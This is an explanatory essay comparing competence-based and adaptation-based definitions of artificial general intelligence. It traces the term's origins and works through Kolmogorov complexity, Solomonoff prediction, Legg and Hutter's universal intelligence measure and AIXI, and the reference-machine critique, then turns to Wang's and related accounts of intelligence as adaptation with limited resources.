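# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence: Adaptive Pattern Recognition and Broad Competence

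## Two ways of defining general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose intelligence extends well beyond one kind of task. A program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays does not qualify, however well it performs. Researchers disagree about what else the term should require, mainly whether a system must already be competent at many tasks or must be able to learn new ones. For example, one hypothetical system could practice a thousand trades, from plumbing to tax law, but never learn another, while a second could start with no trade but learn any of them in a week.

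Competence definitions define intelligence by how many tasks a system performs and how well, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Under these definitions, the thousand-trade system is far ahead. The fast learner scores zero on its first day and, if it learns the trades one at a time, needs about nineteen years to catch up. Adaptation definitions define intelligence by how well a system learns to cope with tasks or environments that nobody prepared it for. (An environment is whatever a system acts on and receives observations and rewards from.) Under these definitions, the fast learner ranks higher because it can become competent at a new trade in a week, while the thousand-trade system can't learn one at all.

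Fast learning depends on patterns, which are regularities in data that let someone describe the data more briefly or predict it better than chance. A plumber who understands water pressure does not have to memorise every house separately, but a trade made up of a million unrelated facts would take anyone a long time to learn. So an adaptation definition partly defines general intelligence as the ability to find whatever regularities a new task contains.

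The contrast is less clear in real systems. A large language model acquires its many skills by learning to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. Whether it still counts as a learner after training depends partly on whether one judges the finished model alone or together with its training process.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. He feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise relations between great powers, and he wanted a name for AI that could run a war economy without people. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human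 intelligence.

Gubrud emphasized that last requirement. The machines had to be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious, or to have any competence that the job did not call for. This definition is based on competence in industrial and military work, although the word "acquire" also allows for learning. He also pointed out that a factory could copy such a machine without putting each copy through a 20-year education. Learning would then have to happen only once, so a person worried about armies of machines has less reason to care whether every copy can still learn.

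The phrase was later coined a second time, independently. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not especially taken with the phrase, but he preferred it to the other options and liked its echo of the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

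The exact year of the suggestion is a little uncertain, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts it in 2001. By August 2002, Voss (2002) had used the phrase in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the forthcoming book, which was then called *Real AI* and had the new phrase in its subtitle. Voss gave an almost purely adaptation-based definition of general intelligence, describing it as "the ability to learn anything", by which he meant a set of skills that belong to no particular domain and let a system acquire knowledge of many domains.

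The book came out under Legg's title, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) required an AGI to handle many kinds of difficult problem in different settings, and also to learn how to deal with problems it knew nothing about at first. They also asked for some self-understanding and self-control, which most later definitions dropped. They opened with a complaint from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Enough dumb specialists bundled together would make the thousand-trade system, which was clearly not what the editors wanted. The blank fast learner does not meet their description either, at least not at first.

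So neither family of definitions can be called the original one. Gubrud leaned towards what a system can do and Voss towards its ability to learn, while Goertzel and Pennachin wanted both and conceded that the term was not fully well defined. In introducing a later volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel again combined general-purpose capability with the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas, and they still treated the precise definition of AGI as something the field had to study.

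### Learning, doing and scope

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rival definitions along two axes. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of the idea that human intelligence is general, is one of the paper's four authors. The first axis separates AI that can learn to do tasks from AI that can do them out of the box, which is the contrast between the fast learner and the thousand-trade system. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

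The scope axis is needed because the learn/do axis doesn't specify which tasks count. A system that learns any human trade in a week may still fail at tasks that no human could learn. The scope "anything important" includes predicting how a protein folds, which no unaided person can do, while "anything humans can do" includes juggling with the eyes shut, which hardly anyone needs to do. The word "important" is imprecise, since Goldfeder and colleagues leave open whether economic value, social agreement or something else should define it, and two judges could interpret it differently.

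Four well-known definitions illustrate the grid. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". François Chollet, who designed a widely used set of puzzles for testing AI, defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much skill a system gains relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

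| Definition | Learn or do | Scope | What blurs the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable | An agent that does not know its environment has to learn about it to score well |
| Chollet | Learn | Tasks within the human range | A tester still has to measure the skill that the system ends up with |
| Hassabis | Do | Anything humans can do, if it is cognitive | Learning is itself a cognitive task that humans do |
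| OpenAI | Do | Important things humans do | The list of valuable jobs changes, so a system that cannot learn will fall behind it |

The last column matters because most of these definitions are hybrids to some degree. Legg and Hutter's is the hardest to classify. Goldfeder and colleagues put it on the doing side because, they argue, it rewards ability over adaptability. Yet the measure covers so many environments that nobody could prepare an agent for all of them, so a high score would have to come largely from learning on the spot. One could fairly call it an adaptation definition that uses performance as its measure.

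Goldfeder and colleagues also consider a third axis, from observable capability to subjective experience, for people who think a machine without experiences only simulates intelligence. They set it aside because it gives engineers no test that a system could fail. Gubrud had also set aside subjective experience in 1997.

### What a definition is for, and how to judge one

People want a definition of AGI for several purposes, which have different requirements. A definition that sets a research goal can be fairly loose as long as it points work in a good direction; Goertzel and Pennachin wanted one that would usefully guide people building systems. Measurement requires a more precise definition. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear way to operationalise general intelligence, that is, to turn it into a procedure that yields a score, people both underrate and overhype today's systems,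 and policymakers have little to build rules on. Forecasters need an event that will either have happened by a certain date or not. When a contract's terms depend on whether AGI has arrived, the parties need a verdict that holds up even if one of them stands to lose a great deal of money by accepting it.

Policymakers may prefer either kind of definition, depending on what worries them. An official planning for unemployment mostly wants to know which jobs machines can do now, and how cheaply. An official worried about what a system might do after its release has more reason to ask how quickly it could learn to do something its makers never tested.

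The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for this sort of work, in which a vague everyday concept is replaced with a sharper one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old word. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. His example was the zoologists' concept of fish. Everyday speech had once counted whales as fish, but zoologists excluded them because a concept without whales supported far more generalisations, which justified some loss of similarity.

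These criteria fit AGI well. Similarity rules out a definition under which a pocket calculator is generally intelligent. It also counts against one under which an ordinary adult is not, though the whale example shows that such a mismatch doesn't always disqualify a definition. Most published definitions are weakest on exactness. People most often forget fruitfulness, which is largely an empirical matter. It depends on whether a system's score under the definition predicts anything else about the system, such as how well it will do at work nobody has tried it on. Even an exact definition, such as "scores above 90 on this particular exam", may predict nothing beyond performance on that exam.

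Goldfeder and colleagues propose that a definition should describe something feasible, be internally consistent, and allow people to assess progress towards it. The last criterion overlaps with Carnap's exactness. Feasibility makes sense as a requirement for a goal, but much less for a concept. Physicists find the frictionless plane useful though none exists, and a measure of intelligence could be useful even if nothing ever reaches the top of its scale.

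### Precision and generality

Precision and generality are the main properties for comparing the two families of definitions. A definition's precision is the degree to which different judges who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict. Its generality is the range of systems and tasks to which it applies.

The generality of a definition is different from the breadth of a system, though the two are easy to confuse. Breadth is the range of tasks or domains in which a system performs to a stated level. "Achieving goals in a wide range of environments" is a very general definition that can be applied even to a thermostat, which has almost no breadth. A checklist of what educated adults can do is less general. It might identify a very broad machine, but it can't be used to sensibly assess an octopus, or a program that controls a power grid and has no language. When Goertzel writes that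 no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, he means breadth.

More precise definitions tend to be less general because people make them precise by fixing details such as the tasks, the comparison group, the tools and the pass mark. Each fixed detail leaves judges less to argue about, but also excludes systems or tasks that do not fit it. Loosening the details allows those cases back in, but introduces phrases such as "a wide range", which each judge has to interpret.

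*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published monograph, proposes a stage between narrow and general AI. Kriuk wants a definition that people can check by counting, so he counts hyperparameters, the settings that human designers choose for a learning system, such as how large a step it takes at each update. He considers a system more adaptive the fewer hyperparameters it needs to stay competitive across diverse tasks. This makes the definition somewhat more precise, but less than it seems, because someone must still judge what counts as "competitive" and "diverse". The count itself is also arguable, since Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt as a kind of hyperparameter. The definition is also much less general, because nobody can say how many hyperparameters a person has, so it cannot compare a machine with a human.

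The word "general" raises the same tension. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026, lists four readings of it. One is that an AGI can solve all problems. Critics attack this reading, but no AGI researcher has proposed it; he and Goertzel had claimed only "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A second reading, that an AGI can solve whatever humans can solve, is intuitive and popular, but it ties intelligence to one species. A third is that an AGI can try to solve every problem it can represent. This has support from cognitive science, but critics call it vague. A system that tries and fails still satisfies it, and judges will differ over what counts as trying.

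The remaining reading is that an AGI can solve all computable problems. Its scope is enormous, and Wang grants that it is accurate, since mathematicians can formalise it fully. The objection is that it is unrealistic. AIXI, the theoretical agent that best fits this reading, is not computable, so no one can build it. Exactness in Carnap's sense is therefore not enough for precision. Judges may agree on every symbol of a definition and still have no verdicts to compare, because none of them can carry out the calculation.

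## Theory: intelligence as finding patterns in any environment

AIXI comes from a line of theory that gives "finding patterns" an exact definition. The theory starts with strings of symbols, then covers predicting the next symbol, and ends with a score for any agent acting in an unknown environment.

### Patterns as short descriptions

Someone dictating a string of 1,000 characters that alternates between "a" and "b" could just say "ab, 500 times", which is 13 characters long. If a coin toss had decided each character, there would almost certainly be no such shortcut, and they would have to read out the whole string.

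Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Theorists call the particular machine they choose the reference machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has a tiny complexity because a very short program can print zeros in a loop.

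Patterns in this sense are rare, and almost every long string is noise. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on K. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the length of that interpreter, whatever the string. A few thousand extra bits hardly matter for a string as long as a book, but they can affect K more than the contents of a 20-bit string do.

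No procedure can compute K for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program prints, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which. People can find better upper limits on K, as file-compression software does, without knowing how far those limits are from the true value.

Goertzel's definition of a pattern is looser and works with many measures of simplicity. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines a pattern in y as a pair, a process f and an ingredient x, that together produce y and are together simpler than y:

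f ∗ x = y, and σ(f) + σ(x) < σ(y)

Here σ might be length in some language, with smaller values for simpler things. In the alternating string, f is "500 times" and x is "ab". Goertzel also gives each pattern an intensity, the fraction by which it reduces the original value of σ. In this example the intensity is almost 99%, ignoring the small amount added by combining the parts. Program length and running time are both possible choices for σ. This flexibility makes his definition more general than Kolmogorov's but less precise, because two judges who measure simplicity differently can disagree about whether a pattern exists.

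### From patterns to predictions

Intelligence tests often ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because the k-th number is 2k. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Both formulas fit the four numbers equally well, so people choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor.

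In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a calculation. A Solomonoff predictor treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what produced the data, and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then drops every program that contradicts the data so far and predicts the next symbol by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. If, for illustration, the rule 2k took 10 bits to write and the long formula took 30, the simple rule would start with about a million times the weight.

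Hutter proved that if a computable rule generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, the predictor's total number of mistakes cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This is a very clear case of adaptation, because the predictor starts with no information about what kind of computable rule it faces, yet after finitely many errors it is always right.

The guarantee holds on any reference machine, but the choice of machine still affects early predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that, for any short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any desired continuation. The effect fades as data accumulate, and giving the predictor existing scientific knowledge first would make almost any sequence a long one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) criticizes the method for both its dependence on a machine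 and its uncomputable weights, and concludes that Solomonoff did not provide a universal starting point for science or AI.

### From predictions to goals

A definition of intelligence arguably needs goals as well as prediction, because a perfect predictor that never acted would be of little use. Goertzel describes a mind as a system for recognising patterns in itself and in the world, including which procedures tend to achieve which goals in which contexts. On this view, intelligence is partly the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

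Goertzel uses "complex" to mean containing a rich variety of patterns. A rainforest is complex in this sense, but random noise is not, because it has hardly any patterns despite its very high Kolmogorov complexity.

He does not think any single number captures intelligence, and he treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of it that people can quantify. His account suggests useful questions about a system, such as which patterns it learns most easily and how it finds patterns in itself. But two people could answer all of these questions and still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent.

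### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they assumed very little about the agent. An agent, written π, is anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count may do better by switching to zero or two. The agent gets no instructions in any of these environments and has to work out what to do from the rewards, much as an animal in training does.

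The full measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. They also don't have to choose how much less a later reward should count, because each environment determines how large its rewards are over time.

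E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It includes environments that involve chance, such as a game of dice. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are also computable in this sense.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) applies Solomonoff's preference for simplicity to environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score. AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score. It weighs every environment that fits its history, considers all possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

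The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random misses every regularity and scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores low, because it can only play chess, and chess is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. An agent that also remembers its previous moves does better still, for example in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions. Planning helps too. In another of their environments, an agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to climb a playground slide, because climbing earns nothing and resting at the bottom earns a small reward. An agent that plans ahead can climb and then slide down for sixteen times what resting would have earned at that moment.

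They are unsure where people would rank on the scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with it.

### Why a high score requires adaptation

The formula measures only reward, but an agent needs to adapt to score highly because it does not know which environment it is in and many simple environments require opposite behaviour.

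Suppose an agent could be in either of two equally simple worlds. In one, pressing "up" earns a reward, and in the other, pressing "down" does. The reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always presses "up" gets 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. Every other fixed sequence of presses also averages 0.5, so an agent can do better only by responding to what happens. For example, an agent that tries "up" and switches if it gets no reward earns 1 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.75.

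The second agent loses half of the available reward in the "down" world because it needs one round to find out which world it is in. In general, the score penalises slow learning, since an agent cannot recover the rewards it misses while learning.

The measure requires adaptive behaviour, but not necessarily a learning mechanism. In principle, a huge table could list a good response to every possible history. It would switch from "up" to "down" at the right moment even though nothing inside it ever changed. Legg and Hutter are willing to call such a table intelligent because they only care how well an agent performs. People who want a definition to describe what goes on inside a mind will find this unsatisfying.

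### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, so the weights do too, and the choice of machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. The following invented example has only three environments. Agent A is perfect in the first and useless in the others, while agent B gets 0.6 in all three. Switching to a second reference machine swaps the complexities of the first two environments.

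| | Complexity and weight, first machine | Complexity and weight, second machine | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Environment 2 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 5 bits, 0.031 | 5 bits, 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A's score | 0.25 | 0.125 | | |
| B's score | about 0.244 | about 0.244 | | |

A scores slightly higher than B on the first machine, but B scores almost twice as high as A on the second, even though neither agent has changed. The invariance that makes Kolmogorov complexity robust doesn't help much here, because a constant difference in bits becomes a constant factor in the weights. A ten-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

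Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that both machines were simple. Agent B shows why this is plausible. It does about equally well in every environment, so changing the weights has little effect on its score.

Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how bad this dependence can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). They take AIXI as built for one machine, note its first action, and construct an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. A legitimate universal weighting can give this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different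 action scores at least 0.999. They also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some weighting brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so the evidence gradually corrects bad initial beliefs. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that starts out almost certain that any departure from a certain routine will bring it zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns tolerable rewards, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that this belief is false. If the routine predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, AIXI still follows it and does worse than random guessing.

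### Replies to the 2015 result

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Using a natural machine instead would require a satisfactory definition of "natural", which no one has found. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the weights he was looking for do not exist. One could instead require short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard.

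The bad machines may not differ much from the standard one. A machine that makes AIXI keep to its routine until its expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the standard machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up another of Legg and Hutter's suggestions, to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. This rule is at least exact, though a small machine won't necessarily give sensible rankings.

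A little evidence suggests that ordinary choices of machine work. Legg and Joel Veness, who sampled environments to make a practical test, report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the first simple machine they tried behaved sensibly, as did slightly modified versions of it. They describe this as a single data point. The 2015 proofs show that terrible machines exist. Most simple machines could still agree about most agents, but nobody has shown that they do.

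People could also choose the machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that if everyone adopts a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would naturally converge on, the specific choice matters little. The argument concerns learning from data, where the invariance theorems apply. For agents, a convention would still make the definition more precise, because judges would no longer disagree about the weights. But a different choice of machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

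*Realism about the external world* (2026) says that mathematicians in this field usually assert only what is true on every universal machine. Under that rule, we could never rank one agent above another. To rank above B, agent A would have to beat B under every legitimate weighting of environments. Since a weighting can put nearly all its weight on any single environment, A would have to do at least as well as B in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also prove that this is impossible, because one can always build an environment that rewards B's behaviour and punishes A's.

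Averaging over machines doesn't solve the problem either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a mixture over all universal machines belongs to the same class of weightings as those it combines, and someone still has to choose how much each machine counts.

Another option is to judge agents by their long-run performance. Leike and Hutter identify one nontrivial standard of this kind that does not depend on the machine. It requires an agent's average reward to approach the best that it could still obtain. But an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where it can no longer obtain anything good. Meeting the standard also requires an agent to explore so much that it will take actions it knows are probably disastrous.

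Goertzel's generalisation of the formula, "pragmatic general intelligence", keeps the weighted sum but lets the user decide how much each environment counts, and how much each goal counts within an environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's universal intelligence, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hospital presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so the original score mostly reflects skill in very simple environments. Goertzel's users could correct for this by giving hospitals more weight, but they would probably disagree about how much, and each set of weights would produce its own ranking of agents.

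### Does "no free lunch" rule out unlimited generality?

Goldfeder and colleagues mark Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible", partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems. They summarise these theorems as showing that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers a learner that has to work out a yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs. If the learner has seen the right answers for 100 of them, it must guess the other 28. Of all the functions that fit the 100 known answers, exactly half give "yes" for any given unseen combination, so every method of guessing is right half the time when averaged over all functions. On the simpler functions, however, both a neural network and a learner that prefers simple rules do better than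 chance.

The No Free Lunch theorem depends on counting all functions equally, and almost all functions are noise, with no pattern to learn, for the same reason that almost all strings are. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight environments uniformly. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also treats the theorem as a reason to look for more reasonable weights, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to find them. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), a preference for simplicity is enough for learning whenever the data are simple. The theorem as stated therefore does not limit universal intelligence, although Legg and Hutter allow that someone might yet prove a similar limit for computable agents.

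Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a specialist will outperform it. This argument assumes that every task needs its own separate preparation. A system that learns as it works can use its energy on the current task and reuse what it learns wherever tasks share structure. The weights also shrink so fast that a finite part of the sum accounts for nearly all of it. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to the maximum score, for example by storing AIXI's responses to every history up to a certain length. Such a table would be impractically large, so the proof does not show what engineers could build.

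The energy argument is stronger as a claim about practice. Planning in arbitrary environments quickly becomes intractable in the worst case, and training one system on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each. A system specialized in protein folding may well remain better at it than a more general system.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly disputed the claim that people are not general. The two objected that this claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. The point about finite resources is fair, but the fraction is weaker evidence because it again counts every patternless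 function as something that people fail to learn. Their chess example is better evidence, since chess is full of patterns and ordinary computers find many that no grandmaster can.

A measure can be useful even if its top score is unreachable, just as the frictionless plane is useful to physicists. But a measure does need to produce scores, and nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have a stronger objection when they say that the definition is hard to assess.

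### Pattern recognition and model building

Some cognitive scientists would object to putting patterns at the centre of intelligence. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues contrast two views of learning. On the pattern-recognition view, the main aim is prediction, usually for a specific task such as labelling photographs. On the model-building view, the learner tries to work out how the world produces what the learner observes, in order to explain the world as well as predict it. Lake and colleagues think human thought is fundamentally model building, though they allow that pattern recognition can support it by speeding up common inferences.

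The two sides use "pattern" differently. In the algorithmic sense, a pattern is anything that shortens the description of the data, and a good model often shortens it the most. A table of the planets' positions each night for a century is very long. A program that contains the law of gravity, the planets' masses and their starting positions is much shorter, and it prints nearly the same table. With only ten nights of data, the table might be shorter than the program, so a model shortens the description only when there is enough data.

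Compression alone is not enough to learn a causal model. A falling barometer needle predicts storms, and a program that treats the needle as the cause of storms might predict as well as one that treats low air pressure as the cause of both. To tell them apart, someone has to push the needle down by hand and see whether it rains. Passive Solomonoff prediction includes no such intervention. But the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure take the agent's actions as input, so a correct description has to include what happens when the agent pushes the needle. Their notion of a pattern therefore covers causal models, at least where the causes affect what follows from an action.

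A high-scoring agent may still lack a complete causal model. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. Since the measure scores only behaviour, understanding doesn't raise an agent's score unless it improves the agent's behaviour.

The contrast also concerns how to find good models. K is the length of the shortest program and does not include the time needed to find it. *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* (2017), a commentary on Lake and colleagues' paper, observes that neural networks may need more training than people because they learn from scratch, whereas some cognitive models rely more on built-in knowledge. Universal intelligence scores an agent by the rewards it earns, whether its knowledge is built in or learned.

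### An exact definition that nobody can apply

Universal intelligence applies to anything that can act and receive rewards, and it is exact once someone has chosen the reference machine. But nobody can compute it, so people can use it to judge agents only in special cases, such as comparisons between very simple ones.

Legg and Hutter defend this by separating a definition from a test, as mathematicians do with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice people run a series of statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have constructed a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as success on a fixed set of tasks, someone could build a system that succeeded on those tasks without being intelligent.

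This is a good argument for keeping an ideal that goes beyond any test. The comparison is imperfect, though, because changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents but does not change which infinite sequences are random. To apply universal intelligence, judges would have to agree on a machine, a sample of environments and a time limit, as the designers of computable tests have done. Their verdicts would then match more often, but they would be using a narrower definition than the one they started with.

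## Theory: intelligence as efficient learning with limited resources

AIXI has the highest possible universal-intelligence score because it has unlimited time and memory to consider every possible program. Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

### Adapting with too little knowledge

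Wang's "insufficient" means that the system has finite memory and speed, its tasks have deadlines, and it has to accept tasks that nobody planned for. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions. She can't read everything relevant before she treats a patient, and she doesn't know what the next patient will have. A program that has worked through every possible game of noughts and crosses is never in that position, so its perfect play does not make it intelligent in Wang's sense.

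Wang defended the definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), using criteria adapted from Carnap's. The definition is simple enough to fit in a sentence. It stays close to ordinary usage because Wang started from people, though he treats them as examples of intelligence and not as its only standard. It has also been fruitful, at least for Wang, whose Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) works under the conditions it describes, drawing tentative conclusions from limited evidence and revising them as more arrives.

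Its exactness is more doubtful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks whether the words in a definition mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory", for example, does not, because a computer's owner can add memory to it, but no one can add memory to a person. "Adapt" may not either. A person adapts to a new job over several months without anyone altering her brain, whereas a company might adapt a language model by retraining it, giving it written instructions or connecting it to a search engine. Judges could disagree about how much of the adapting the model did itself.

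### Xu's version for AGI

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, tries to separate what AGI researchers agree on from what they dispute. He takes as axioms that an intelligent system can learn and that its memory and speed are limited. By "adapt" he means, externally, that the system's performance tends to improve on some metric when the environment is fairly stable and, internally, that its state changes in certain directions.

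For Xu, intelligence requires adaptation with limited resources, and general intelligence requires adaptation to an open environment. An open environment puts no limit on the problems that may come up, and it may change so much that old regularities stop holding. In such an environment, a system's limited resources will always be insufficient, so Xu considers his "general intelligence" almost equivalent to Wang's "intelligence". He defines an AGI as a computer that can adapt in this way and satisfies "certain principles".

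The choice between "limited" and "insufficient" affects which systems qualify as intelligent. A neural network that learns to label photographs from a fixed dataset has limited resources, but arguably enough for the job. Xu deliberately chose the looser word, "limited", to include such systems. He excludes brute-force search, however hard the problems it solves, because it never learns. He thinks a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training and none during testing, so an examiner who sees only the finished network's answers does not observe its intelligence.

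Xu attributes most of the disagreement to the "certain principles" in his definition. Some researchers would require planning, emotion or symbolic reasoning, while others would add no principles. Two people can therefore accept Xu's definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies. The definition also sets no minimum level. Xu allows that a microbe may be intelligent if it can learn, and he does not say how well a computer must adapt to be an AGI.

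### Experts who never need to adapt

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept much of Wang's account but think it may exclude two kinds of intelligent system. One, the "Resilient Expert", has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close to this in navigation. They use landmarks, the sun's position and, on cloudy days, the polarisation of light, and they track their own speed and direction.

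A "Fragile Genius" does something remarkable but copes badly with uncertainty, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are fragile geniuses, because we would struggle to find food or build shelter without our culture's knowledge and technology. They would therefore give task complexity and success more weight in the definition.

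Crosby and Shevlin quote a partial answer from Wang's 2019 paper, that a system has to be short of knowledge and resources in its overall situation, but not on every task. This answers the objection about the bee, which may navigate easily and still face other problems that it is poorly equipped for. Crosby and Shevlin respond that one can imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain, whom they would still call intelligent. Such an expert would be much like the thousand-trade system.

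The composer is a weaker counterexample. Nobody can give him the rules for writing a great new symphony, so he lacks knowledge even in the activity he is best at. He adapts well in one environment and badly in others, which mainly shows that Wang's definition needs to specify the environment.

The all-round expert is a harder case, which depends largely on how it got its knowledge. If it learned everything it knows, its knowledge is good evidence that it could once adapt. The knowledge is not good evidence of this if an engineer did the learning and installed all of it.

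### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019) emphasizes this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program. Even if the program gets every answer right, Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and Chollet gives the credit to its developer.

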